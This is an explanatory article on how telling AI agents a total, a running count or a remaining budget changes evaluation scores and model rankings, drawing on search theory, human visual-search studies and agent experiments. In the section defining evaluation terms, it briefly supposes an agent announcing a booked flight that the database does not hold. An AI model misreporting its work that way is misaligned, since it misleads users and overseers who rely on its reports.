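# How telling an AI agent the total or its progress changes evaluation results

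## What a task prompt can tell an agent about how much is left

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions (searching the web, running code, moving through a simulated building) and reading the results. Developers, governments and researchers test agents by scoring their work on set tasks, and they use the scores to compare models. Each test begins with a prompt, the text that describes the task. Some prompts also include how many items there are to find, how many the agent has found so far, or how many steps it has left, while others leave this out. This information is usually short and easy to overlook, but it can change where an agent looks, when it stops and whether it finishes.

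### Agents, harnesses and evaluations

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops, and it keeps no memory between calls. The software around it, called the *harness*, supplies its prompts and tools and carries out its actions. When the model writes a request to open a file, the harness opens the file, adds the contents to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop repeats until something ends it. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, define an agent as the whole system of model plus harness. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), uses "scaffolding" for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs them, though many products use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful for questions about prompts.

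An *evaluation* is a set of tasks with a way of scoring each one. The working terms in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* are convenient here. One attempt at a task is a trial (or run), the full record of it is the transcript, the logic that scores it is the grader, and the state of the environment at the end is the outcome. The outcome need not match the agent's account of it: an agent can announce that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. *Completion* means reaching the state that the grader accepts as finished. (Wiedmann and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any run in which the agent submits an answer before its time runs out, right or wrong.)

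### One run from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator hides five objects in a simulated building of twelve rooms. In the prompt, the evaluator asks the agent to collect the hidden objects and call "finish" when done. The agent can enter a room, search it, pick something up or call "finish", and the harness allows 40 actions. The grader passes the run only if the agent holds all five objects at the end.

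An agent searches a room, and the harness returns an observation that lists a desk, a lamp, and a brass key under the lamp. The agent picks up the key. After 20 actions it has searched eight rooms and holds four objects, and the last three rooms were empty. It can now enter a ninth room or call finish, but nothing it has seen shows whether any objects remain. It takes the three empty rooms as a sign that none do and calls finish. The run fails because the agent is one object short, with half its actions unused. Ending a run while required or worthwhile work remains is called *premature stopping*.

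Two real tests resemble this invented one. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, had agents search grids of rooms for balls worth between 1 and 10 points. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, had agents look for task locations on a partly hidden grid map.

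The effect of telling an agent the total depends partly on how a run ends. The agents that Wiedmann and colleagues tested ended a run themselves by calling a finish tool, unless time ran out first. In the rooms test, the harness ended an episode once the agent had collected three objects or used up its moves. When a run ends automatically like this, the agent never has to judge whether it is done, so a stated total might affect where it looks but can't do much to change when it stops.

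### Five kinds of disclosure

Take the run in the building at the point where the agent holds three objects, and change one sentence of the prompt.

| Sentence | Kind | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | no count | nothing; the agent must infer the number from what it finds |
| "There are 5 objects." | total | a fact about the building |
| "You have found 3 of 5." | progress count, with the total | a record of what the agent has done |
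| "Find the remaining 2." | directive | an instruction, with the number left built in |
| "You have 25 actions left." | budget counter | a fact about the agent's own means |

A *total* is the number of items that exist or are wanted in a task, as stated to the agent. Without being told, the agent in this building could be sure of the total only by searching every room. Once it knows the total is five, stopping at four objects is a mistake and searching after five is a waste. The value of knowing this depends on the size of the building and the resources each search takes. The number of items that exist can differ from the number wanted. If the building holds nine objects and the prompt asks for five, the agent knows when to stop but not how crowded the rooms are.

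A *progress count* is a running figure for what the agent has done or found so far, or for what remains. A count of "3" should be redundant when the transcript already contains three pick-ups, but transcripts get long and harnesses trim them. The count can also give the agent feedback on its answers. If the harness takes the figure from the grader and the building contains decoys, a count that doesn't rise after a pick-up shows the agent that the last object was worthless.

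"You have found 3 of 5" and "find the remaining 2" both tell an agent that two objects are left, but the first is a *hint* and the second is a *directive*. A hint gives the agent information or a suggestion and lets it decide what to do, while a directive tells it what to do. If the fourth object is behind a locked door, an agent given the hint can reasonably stop and report three, but an agent given the directive has an order it can't carry out.

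Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested a similar distinction between records and instructions. They used procurement projects rather than searches, so their result applies by analogy. In one episode, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking for a repeat. An agent with an accurate checklist noted that the step was done but booked it again anyway. When given a directive stating that the step was already done, the agent booked nothing. Over 128 episodes per condition, a Qwen3 model without per-turn reasoning succeeded in 38% with the bare transcript, 55% with the checklist and 84% with directives. The imperative wording doesn't explain all of the improvement from checklist to directives, because the software that issued the directives also worked out which step the user meant, while agents with the checklist had to do this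 themselves. The gaps narrowed when reasoning was switched on.

A *budget counter* is a running figure for the steps, calls, tokens or time the agent has left. It contains no information about the objects. An agent with 25 actions can afford the remaining rooms, and an agent with two had better grab what it can see. Agents don't always make use of the figure. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave models a fixed number of queries, stated at the outset, to find the highest reward in a hidden tree. GPT-5 reached 58% of the maximum with 36 queries and 77% with 60, where a search rule of a few lines of code reached 94% and 97%. The models tended to commit early to one promising branch. This is a relative of premature stopping, except that the agent goes on spending its budget in the wrong place. (The experiment stated a budget; it did not test a running counter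 against silence.)

### What a success rate leaves out

*Exploration* means acting to learn what the environment contains, and *exploitation* means using what the agent already knows. Entering the ninth room is exploration, while going back to the second room for an object the agent saw and left there is exploitation. A run can fail because the agent does too little of either, and the score is the same in both cases.

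Grams and colleagues put this into a formula. Let R* be the most points that any player could collect in an episode, R<sub>σ</sub> the most that a perfect player could collect using only what the agent has seen, and R the points the agent did collect. Then

R* − R = (R* − R<sub>σ</sub>) + (R<sub>σ</sub> − R)

The first bracket is the loss from not having looked, and the second is the loss from not using what the agent found. By the last episode in the rooms test, Llama 3.3 and o1-mini had lost similar shares of the points on offer, 0.50 and 0.43. But 0.27 of Llama's loss came from not having looked, compared with 0.06 of o1-mini's. The prompt had asked for information, so o1-mini was not at fault for neglecting the points. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would score differently, but the same arithmetic applies to any model.

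Perfect scores can also hide differences in how agents search. In the grid-map test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time. Park and colleagues found that the two searched alike until about halfway through a run, after which Gemini kept moving into unseen cells and Claude headed for its target through familiar ones. Neither habit lowered the score on those maps. In the building, adding "there are 5 objects" to the prompt might cut a search from twelve rooms to eight while the success rate stays at 100%. An evaluator would have to read the transcripts to notice. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, treats summary statistics as insufficient on their own and asks evaluators to keep full logs.

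### Confounds and interactions

Now put two models through the building test. The harness for model A happens to include "there are 5 objects" and the harness for model B does not. A scores 78% and B scores 66%. Suppose someone then goes back and fills in the other two cells (all of these figures are invented):

| | No count | "There are 5 objects." |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 78% |
| Model B | 66% | 70% |

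A's 12-point lead came from a *prompt confound*, a difference in prompts that coincides with the difference being measured, so that their effects can't be told apart. The full table does separate them. Without a count, A trails by 6 points. The sentence giving the count raises A's score by 18 points, which turns that deficit into a 12-point lead.

Developers can introduce confounds unintentionally. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) reports a simulation with embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. Giving one model the prompt that suited it best while leaving the other models on the default was enough to change its leaderboard position. A developer could create the same effect simply by reporting results with the prompt that worked during development.

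Giving both models the same prompt removes the confound, but the result can still depend on which prompt they share. In the invented table, B leads by 6 points when neither model is given a count, and A leads by 8 when both are given the total. The two comparisons are equally fair, but the winner changes because stating the total adds 18 points to A's score and only 4 to B's. The 14-point difference between those gains is the *model-by-prompt interaction*, the amount by which a change of prompt affects one model's score more than another's. Readers can't detect this interaction from a published result that covers only one column.

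Interactions this large do occur. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) gave two small models the same school science questions under the same prompts. Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points when the prompt held no worked examples and led by 16.6 when it held two, an interaction of 20.4 points. Llama's score dropped with the two examples in the prompt, but not when they were given as earlier chat turns, so layout caused much of it. The questions were multiple-choice and involved no agent, so the result applies to counts only by analogy.

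Agents show the same pattern. When Park and colleagues replaced the abstract symbols in their grid task with the names of pasta ingredients, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate stayed at 25%, even though it explored worse and exploited better.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest case to a disclosed total. A user asks an agent to cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations carry that name. When the search returned only one record, 36 older agents cancelled (or did the equivalent in similar tasks) in 79% of runs on average. When the result also included the line "total_matches: 2" and a flag for further results, the figure fell to 54%. For three of the newest Claude and GPT models, it fell from above 90% to zero, and these models opened the second record every time. The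 disclosed total therefore led some agents to explore, while many others still acted on the first record. The task was a short one in which the agent had to choose a record, and the count appeared in a tool result instead of the prompt, so the findings are closely relevant to open-ended search but do not test it.

Each score in such a table can also change when the same model repeats the same task under the same prompt; this is called *run-to-run variation*. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each configuration of their agents five times, and in 42% of configurations some runs finished and others did not. Studies that split scores into parts therefore keep this variation separate from the interaction, as *MedicalHarness* (2026) does for models and harnesses.

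Giving every model the same prompt is not always the right aim. *Elicitation*, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, may call for a different prompt for each model. According to the International Network's guidance, a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do. An evaluator who tunes the prompt for each model is comparing best efforts, which is legitimate as long as readers know that the prompts differed.

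### When a count belongs in the task

Even so, stating the total is not cheating. In the reservation case, an agent needs the count to avoid cancelling the wrong person's flight, and without it has little reason to hesitate. Anthropic advises that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. If the grader requires five objects but the prompt mentions only "some objects", an agent that stops at four has arguably failed because the task was badly written.

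Whether a prompt should include the total depends on the job the test simulates. A warehouse worker looking for missing parcels generally knows how many are missing. A security reviewer doesn't know how many flaws a program has, so a prompt that gives the number makes the test easier than the real job.

Changing the sentence causes problems when nobody notices or reports the change. An evaluator who sees agents giving up at four objects and adds "there are 5 objects" may well have improved the task, but the new scores are no longer comparable with the old ones, because models tested after the edit have an advantage. The International Network asks evaluators who revise a prompt to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected results.

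## How knowing the total should change a search

Suppose an evaluator adds "there are 5 objects" to a prompt, and agents then search for longer. The longer search could be an improvement or a waste of actions, depending on what the agents had already found. To tell which, the evaluator needs to know what a perfectly rational searcher would have done with and without the sentence. For simple searches, the evaluator can calculate this using probability theory.

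### Two formulas for the next place

Take M places that look alike from the outside, N of which hold an item. A searcher has looked in n of them and found k items. If it knows N, it can subtract: N − k items remain in M − n places, so the chance that the next place holds one is

(N − k) / (M − n)

This holds if the items are scattered at random, at most one to a place, and the searcher never misses an item or checks the same place twice.

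A searcher that doesn't know N has to estimate from its own finds. The usual treatment supposes that every place independently holds an item with the same probability p, and that the searcher starts out regarding every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a *uniform prior*). The chance for the next place is then

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced this formula, the *rule of succession*, in the 18th century. It is the average of all possible values of p, each weighted by how probable it makes the record so far, which is proportional to p<sup>k</sup>(1 − p)<sup>n−k</sup>. The extra 1 and 2 come from the uniform prior, which has the same effect as if the searcher had seen one full place and one empty one before it began.

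When the total is unknown, finding an item raises the estimated chance that each remaining place holds one, and an empty place lowers it. Knowing the total reverses both effects, because a find leaves fewer items to look for, while an empty place leaves the same number of items in fewer places.

Both formulas appear in work on how birds should decide when to leave a patch of food. Green (2004), in *A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy*, shows that a forager that doesn't know the total can average the known-total formula over every total it thinks possible, weighting each by how well it fits what it has found so far. If every total from 0 to M starts out equally likely, that average equals the rule of succession.

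### Twenty places, five items

Suppose M is 20, N is 5, and each search subtracts 0.2 of an item's value from the searcher's reward. A searcher that considers only the next place should continue whenever the chance of finding an item there is above 0.2.

| Places searched | Items found | Chance, total known | Chance, total unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
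| 12 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 13 | 5 | 0 | 0.40 |

After 12 places and 1 find, the informed searcher goes on because it knows that four items lie in the last eight places. The uninformed searcher expects only about one more item there, so it stops. After 13 places and 5 finds, the informed searcher stops because nothing is left, while the uninformed one goes on because it has been doing well. Its estimate never drops below 0.2, so it searches all seven remaining places and finds nothing, wasting effort worth 1.4 items.

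These positions aren't especially rare. With five items hidden at random, a searcher finds exactly one after looking in 12 places about 5% of the time, and all five after looking in 13 places about 8% of the time. But with three finds after 12 places, knowing the total hardly changes the estimate, and both searchers continue.

Disclosing the total can therefore lengthen or shorten a search, and neither change shows greater skill, because both searchers reason correctly from what they know. After 12 places and 1 find, the informed searcher continues and the other stops, so an evaluator comparing their transcripts might call the informed searcher persistent and the other a quitter. After 13 places and 5 finds, the informed searcher stops and the other continues, so the evaluator would have to reverse those judgments.

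The uniform prior makes the uninformed searcher expect ten items at the outset, twice the real number, but the example depends little on that overestimate. A searcher that began by expecting a quarter of the places to be full could use (k + 1) / (n + 4) instead. Its estimates would be 0.13 and 0.35 where the table has 0.14 and 0.40, and its decisions would be the same. A searcher with a confident and accurate prior, though, would gain little from being told the total. Something similar may well hold for language models, whose guesses about a typical task presumably come from training. The same total could be far from one model's guess and close to another's. That alone could produce a model-by-prompt interaction, even if the two models searched equally well.

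### Looking past the next place

Green warns that the shortcut of comparing the next place with the cost isn't always optimal, because a searcher gains information as well as items. In the 20-place example, an uninformed searcher with one find after 10 places estimates a 0.17 chance of a find in the next place, which is below the cost. Searching the eleventh place is still barely worthwhile, because a find there would raise the searcher's estimate for every remaining place. If it is empty, the searcher should stop.

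The shortcut can mislead the informed searcher too. Say one item is left among eight places. The chance for the next place is only 0.125, but a searcher that keeps going until it finds the item will look in 4.5 places on average, and so pay 0.9 for something worth 1. If the last item is somewhere among fifteen places, the average cost is 1.6, and the searcher should leave it there. A rational searcher can therefore know that a fifth item exists and still stop at four. (Under a grader that passes only a full set, the last item carries the whole score, and stopping at four is a mistake again. An agent needs to know how the grader treats a missing item as well as how many items there are.)

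Green analyzes an experiment by Lima in which downy woodpeckers searched artificial trees with 24 holes each. Sixty percent of the trees were empty and the rest held exactly twelve seeds, so a bird that found one seed could infer the total. If flying to a new tree takes as long as searching four holes, the best rule is to leave if the first three holes are empty, and also to leave after finding nine seeds in the first nine or ten holes, because the last three seeds aren't worth the time. A bird that searched every hole of every tree would find food at 56% of the best possible rate. The real birds gave up at quite variable points and still achieved about 94%. Green concludes that one should judge a forager by its rate of finding food and not by how closely it follows the ideal rule. The same applies to AI agents, whose results may suffer very little from an odd-looking stopping point.

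### Four ways a stated total can act on a language model

The ideal searcher uses the total only as evidence. An agent that did the same would search longer when its finds fell short of the total, stop when they reached it, and give up sooner if searching took more effort.

But a model may also treat the number as a target, as one would expect from an agent that takes suggestions as orders. It then keeps searching until it has five, however much effort that takes, and stops at five even if a sixth is obvious.

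The total may instead work as *assurance* that the task is solvable. The agent knows that the objects exist, so an empty room gives it no reason to suspect that the test is broken. If so, "there is at least one object" should help as much as "there are 5 objects". Both should help mostly in runs where the agent has found nothing yet, and the agent should not be especially likely to stop at five.

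Finally, a number can be a *cue to difficulty or pace*. An agent told to find fifty objects may expect a longer job than one told to find two, so it might plan more, skim each room faster or write shorter notes. These changes should appear from its first actions, before it has found anything. An agent that stops at a stated deadline with work undone may be responding to a number in a similar way.

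With a true total, these four can look much alike. They come apart when the total is wrong, or when nobody has asked the agent to reach it:

| The total acts as | Too low (4 stated, 5 exist) | Too high (7 stated, 5 exist) | True, but the user wants only one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Stops at 4 | Goes on after 5, then doubts the number as empty places mount up | Uses it to judge how crowded the rooms are; stops at 1 |
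| Target | Stops at 4 | Goes on regardless of cost, or pads the list with doubtful finds | Collects 5 anyway |
| Assurance | No special stop at 4 | Same as with the true total | Keeps looking for longer before the first find; stops at 1 |
| Cue to pace | Works as if the job were smaller | Works as if the job were larger | Changes pace anyway |

An agent that treats the stated total as evidence will eventually discover through its search if the total is too high. For example, an agent might be told that 20 places contain seven items, with at most one in each. If it has found only five after searching 19 places, it knows the total is wrong because the last place can't hold two. But if the total is too low, the agent stops early and never sees the evidence against it. An evaluator who understates the total can therefore cap every agent's score without any transcript looking strange.

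Adding the sentence and measuring the success rate isn't enough to distinguish the four responses. Replacing "5" with "at least one" isolates the effect of assurance. Raising the cost of each search should change the behavior of an agent that weighs evidence, but not that of an agent with a quota. Even with these tests, one model may respond in several of these ways at once. In the reservation test, for example, the newest models opened a second record after reading "total_matches: 2". They may have inferred that the first record could be the wrong one, or they may have opened two records just because the total was two.

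### People who search for several targets

Psychologists have studied this problem in people for decades, largely because radiologists and baggage screeners face it. In most of the experiments, people look for shapes in a picture, so the results apply to AI agents only by analogy. *A Bayesian Optimal Foraging Model of Human Visual Search* says that the number of targets in a real search is usually variable and unknown, so searchers must decide when to stop looking, and that they miss many targets.

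People adjust their searches to what they expect to find. In *Human search strategies are informed by complex target distribution statistics*, Cain, Vul and colleagues gave separate groups displays with the same average number of targets but different amounts of clustering. People searched for longer after a find when targets tended to come in clusters, much as the rule of succession implies they should. A known maximum can instead shorten the search. In *Component processes in free-viewing visual search*, participants knew that a display could hold up to three targets. When three were present, they searched for less time and more often ended the search themselves, presumably because they knew after the third find that there were no more.

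The closest human parallel to editing a prompt is an experiment in *Great expectations* (Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff, 2021). Every display contained one or two T shapes among L-like distractors, and participants had 15 seconds to click on the Ts. One group of students read that each display would have "1 or 2 targets". The other read "up to 2 targets", with the false explanation that a display could have 0, 1 or 2. The task was otherwise the same, and neither group learned during the main session whether its answers were right.

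The students who thought a display might be empty gave up sooner than those who expected at least one target. On displays with a single faint T, they found it 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other group. When they missed it, they had searched for an average of 9.4 seconds, compared with 13.7 for the other group. In the group that expected a target, 31 of 45 people never abandoned a search for a single faint T before time ran out, compared with 1 of 39 in the other group. The gap lasted through all nine blocks of trials. One small drawback was that the group that expected a target also clicked on more distractors.

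Once people had found one T, the wording made little difference, and the two groups found both targets at similar rates, 56% and 53%. A rational searcher would behave this way, because both sentences leave the same doubt about a second target. The result also fits the idea of assurance, since "1 or 2" was useful because it ruled out an empty display. However, the students weren't randomly assigned to the groups. Cox and colleagues tested one group in late January and the other over the following two weeks, so a difference between the cohorts could have contributed to the results, though it would have to be one that affected only the first find.

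### Misses after a first find

People who have found one target often miss the next. Radiologists named this *satisfaction of search*, on the theory that a reader who has found one abnormality feels finished and stops. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, review that theory and two others. One is that finding a target primes people to look for more of the same kind, and the other is that keeping the first target in mind uses up attention and memory. They find some support for each theory and judge that none explains all the errors. The evidence for early stopping was especially mixed. In one experiment, radiologists spent just as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. But people who searched for less time after finding one target missed more second targets, and people who expected a second target searched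 for longer.

Newer evidence favors early stopping as an explanation, at least in one kind of task. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, asked 60 people to find faint faces hidden in forest scenes, and told them that each scene held zero, one or two. People found a hard face 58% of the time when it was alone and 48% when the scene also held an easy one. When they missed the hard face, they had searched for 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing, but 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy face. The people who stopped soonest after finding a face tended to show the largest drop. Eighteen radiologists showed a similar drop, from 69% to 50%.

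Participants did miss faces, but under the formulas a miss doesn't prove that the decision to stop was wrong. Each person saw 36 scenes with an easy face, and only 12 of those held a second face. Of the 24 scenes without an easy face, 12 held a hard one. So the chance that a face remained was one in three after an easy find, and one in two when there was no easy face to find. With 30 minutes for 60 scenes, stopping somewhat earlier after a find was sensible if participants had picked up on those frequencies, though nobody had told them what they were.

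### The same test on vision-language models

*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested for the same weakness in models that take images as input. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 counted the Ts in pictures containing one to four black Ts among black Ls, with up to 32 letters in all. Claude gave the exact number in 97% of pictures and GPT-5.5 in 99%. Neither showed a significant tendency to undercount, which would be expected if finding one T made them miss the rest. GPT-5.5 reasoned at length to do this, averaging more than a thousand reasoning tokens on the most crowded pictures.

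That result is reassuring about models' perception but provides little evidence about when they stop searching. The question "How many letter Ts are in this image?" requires an exhaustive search, so a model that stopped after one T would have misread it. In the human studies, the searcher decides when to stop. Wick also collected no new human data, so its comparison with humans relies on earlier findings from other displays.

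Another of Wick's experiments bears more directly on when a model stops searching. Models had to say whether a red T was present among red Ls and black Ts. In people, adding letters lengthens the search most when the target is absent, because ruling it out means checking nearly everything. GPT-5.5 showed the reverse, using about 5 more reasoning tokens per added letter when the target was present and 3 more when it was absent. Wick considers the explanation that models work to confirm a target they have found but quit early when the answer is "no". But when all the letters were black, GPT-5.5 showed the human pattern, with 12.5 tokens per added letter for absent targets and 3.8 for present ones. So it doesn't quit early in every search.

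Unlike the people in these experiments, who see a whole picture at once, an agent has to act to reveal each room, file or web page. People also see dozens or hundreds of displays and can learn what to expect, whereas an agent usually starts every run afresh, with only its training and its prompt to go on. And nobody can say how many places there are to search on the open web, so an agent there can't compute (N − k) / (M − n). It can still use the total to stop, because once k equals N nothing remains to be found, however large M is. If it runs out of promising places with four of five items found, it also knows, as it wouldn't without the total, that it has overlooked something or failed to look somewhere, which gives it a reason to go back over places it has already searched.

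## Experiments that show agents a running count or a budget

An ideal searcher with a good memory would gain nothing from a progress count, and would use a budget counter to decide what else to try with the budget it had left. Language models react less predictably, and the same few words can lead one model to finally give an answer and another to withhold one.

### A summary of past choices

In an early test, *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave models a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options that pay out at random. In the main version, the model had 100 presses to earn as much as it could from five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the other four 40%. A player who settles on a button after a few lucky presses may never learn that another one is better.

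Krishnamurthy and colleagues always stated the number of rounds in the prompt and varied five other features. The story was about buttons or advertisements, and the framing either suggested balancing exploration with exploitation or was neutral. The history was either a raw list of rounds or a summary giving the number of presses and the average payout for each button. The model chose one button or gave probabilities for all of them, and it either reasoned in writing first or didn't. The summary is a kind of progress count, although the model could have calculated everything in it from the raw list.

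The only setup that worked was GPT-4 with the buttons story, the suggestion to explore, the summary, and a reminder at the end of the prompt to reason step by step, with randomness in the replies turned off. In all ten runs, this agent pressed the best button at least once in the second half. With the plainest prompt, five runs out of ten failed to do this. There were six failures with only the summary added, seven with only the suggestion added, and three with both plus an ordinary request for reasoning.

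Ten runs are too few to distinguish five failures from seven, or even three from none with much confidence. The evidence for the winning prompt is better, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested it in 40 runs of 200 rounds each and saw very few such failures. The same prompt failed without the summary. The summary therefore seems to have helped only in combination with other changes to the prompt, and an evaluator who added one sentence at a time to the plain prompt would have concluded that the summary was useless. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from June 2023 and a compressed 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current agents.

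### Searches that quietly fail

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested a budget counter directly in a much larger experiment, using agents with a search tool that sometimes silently stopped working. The questions came from HotpotQA, a collection in which each answer depends on facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question had its own library of ten paragraphs, including the two needed to answer it. An agent could search, look up a keyword or finish with an answer, and the harness allowed eight actions, counting the answer. When a search failed, the tool returned a paragraph from another question's library.

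The tool followed one of six schedules: it worked throughout, failed throughout, failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, or worked for two results and then failed for good. An agent that always gave up at the first failure would therefore miss the recoveries, and one that never gave up would waste its budget on sources that never recovered. Zhang and colleagues averaged success over the six schedules, using 300 questions for most models.

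After each result, the harness copied the conversation and asked the copy whether that result had been useful, so the agent itself never saw the question. Agents correctly called a dead source's results useless 97–100% of the time, but they mostly kept searching. After judging five results in a row useless, Llama-3.1-8B answered on 1 of 282 questions and Qwen3-8B on 1 of 292. Claude Haiku 4.5 used its whole budget on 282 of 284 such questions. When the harness forced it to answer after the fifth useless result, it was right on 114 of them.

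These agents had some excuse, since the basic prompt mentioned neither the limit nor that a missing answer counted as wrong. Other conditions supplied what was missing:

| Condition | What it adds |
|---|---|
| No cue | nothing |
| Permission | the agent may answer from its own knowledge |
| Budget | permission, the eight-action limit, a warning that no answer scores as wrong, and a counter |
| Price | everything in the budget condition, plus a charge of 0.05 points per search or lookup against 1 point for a correct answer |
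| Running count | the agent's last judgment, the number of useless results in a row, and a request to weigh continuing against answering now |

The counter took the form "Actions remaining: 5" and appeared with the question and after every result. But "budget" is a bundle. Comparing it with the permission condition removes one ingredient, while the limit, the warning and the counter always arrive together. The running-count condition is impure too, because it makes the agent stop and choose, and reminds it that answering from what it knows is an option. (In further conditions, the prompt gave a stopping rule or the harness enforced one, which is a matter of directives and control.)

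### Stopping on the evidence or on the clock

A success rate can't show whether an agent stopped because the evidence was poor or because time was running out, so Zhang and colleagues compared decisions made at the same step. Suppose an agent has just seen its fifth result. In one run, all five were useless. In another, the second was useful but the next three were not. An agent that responds to the current streak of useless results should be more likely to answer in the first run, while one that responds only to the time left will be equally likely to answer in either.

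Let t be the number of results so far and s the length of the current streak that the agent judged useless. The *time-matched contrast* is

Δ = P(answer | s = t) − P(answer | 1 ≤ s ≤ t − 2)

Zhang and colleagues calculated Δ after three, four, five and six results and took a weighted average, leaving out the final action, when an agent has to answer or forfeit the question. Δ is positive if agents stop because of the streak and zero if they stop because of how far along they are. It is negative if they answer more readily after seeing something useful. That is often sensible, but it means the length of the streak isn't the main reason they stop.

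The comparison at a fixed step matters because useless results accumulate as an agent takes more steps. A simpler measure compared answering after four or five failures with answering after one or two. On that measure, a simulated agent that always answered on its sixth action scored +0.50 and would have appeared to weigh evidence carefully, but its Δ was zero. A simulated agent that answered after five useless judgments had a Δ of +0.38.

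### Answering at the deadline

Three of the models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All three answered more often on a dead source when told the budget, and 51–79% of their answers came on the eighth action, the last one allowed. Δ ranged from −0.20 to −0.10, with every interval below zero.

Zhang and colleagues then doubled the budget to 16 actions and changed the prompt to match. The median answer moved to the sixteenth action. On dead-source questions, Llama-3.1-8B made 14.4 searches and lookups per question, up from 7.0, but its success rate stayed at about 5%. These medians cover only the questions the agents answered. Even with a counter and a warning, Qwen2.5-7B gave no valid answer on 125 of 300 dead-source questions under the eight-action budget, and Llama gave none on 85.

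Waiting until the deadline can be reasonable when searches carry no penalty, because the source might recover and an answer from memory is as good on the eighth action as on the fourth. The price condition mostly removes this reason to wait, since each search loses points and an agent that takes the penalty into account should search less. The small models still gave 53–86% of their dead-source answers on the final action, and their success was no better than with the budget alone. They seem to have treated the limit as the time to answer rather than as information about how much searching they could do.

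In the running-count condition, the harness told the agents exactly how many useless results they had seen in a row, and they still didn't stop on that number, so losing count was not the problem. Δ was −0.24 for Qwen2.5-7B, −0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.15 for Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues treated this condition as exploratory, but all three intervals lie below zero, though only just for Qwen3-8B.

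### A change of ranking

The cues helped some models far more than others, enough to change which of two came out ahead. These are the success rates over all six schedules:

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 19.2% | 26.3% | Llama by 7.1 points |
| Permission | 21.3% | 26.9% | Llama by 5.6 |
| Budget | 32.8% | 31.2% | Qwen by 1.6 |
| Price | 32.6% | 31.7% | Qwen by 0.9 |
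| Running count | 36.0% | 26.6% | Qwen by 9.4 |

Permission alone leaves Llama in front, so the reversal under the budget must come from the limit, the warning or the counter.

The results for each schedule show how this happens. When the tool worked throughout, the two models had nearly equal success rates, at 43% and 42% with no cue and 43% and 44% with the budget. When the tool failed, Qwen2.5 without a cue tended to answer after a single useless result, so it had often stopped searching before the tool recovered. Where the first two results failed, it succeeded on only 15% of questions. The budget kept it searching and raised its success to 38%. Llama tended to search until it was cut off even without a cue, so it was usually still searching when the tool recovered, and the budget raised its success only from 30% to 35%.

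Whether Llama is the better model here depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. The score without a cue is informative if quitting early is part of the ability being tested. It is less useful for measuring question answering alone, because Qwen2.5 loses points mostly for not having been told how long it had.

How firm is the reversal? Zhang and colleagues give no interval for the gap between two models. Their intervals for differences between conditions, on the same 300 questions, extend up to 3.5 points either way, and a gap between two models could well be less certain than that. Qwen's lead of 1.6 points under the budget may therefore be chance, while the leads of 7.1 and 9.4 points probably aren't. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the main conditions, and the interaction can be calculated for each repeat:

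| Test | Qwen's lead, no cue | Qwen's lead, budget | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, 300 questions | −7.1 | +1.6 | 8.7 |
| Same questions, new random draws | −5.5 | +0.7 | 6.2 |
| 300 fresh questions | −5.9 | +3.4 | 9.3 |
| 292 claims to fact-check | +1.5 | +3.3 | 1.8 |

On HotpotQA, the budget text consistently raised Qwen2.5's score by 6 to 9 points more than Llama's. It moved Qwen ahead every time, but the margins were so small that it is fairer to call the two models level. On the fact-checking task, the ranking did not change, because Qwen already led and both models gained a lot from the budget.

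The running count produced the largest lead in the first table, but Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat that condition on the fresh questions. On the fact-checking task, Llama's success rate fell to 40% with the count, against 55% with no cue, largely because it submitted 339 empty answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked it once more for a real answer in those cases, its success rate rose to 57%. The count had mainly upset the format of Llama's answers, but an evaluator who looked only at the first score would have thought that it made Llama worse at checking facts.

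### Larger models and reasoning

The pattern changes with model size, and Qwen3-32B, the largest open model in the experiment, answered before the deadline. When told the budget, it typically answered a dead-source question on its sixth action, or on its seventh when the budget was doubled. It still wasn't using the evidence to decide when to stop, since its Δ was 0.00, and it made 46% more calls under the doubled budget for no gain. Its success rate over the six schedules rose from 50.9% with no cue to 58.1% with the budget.

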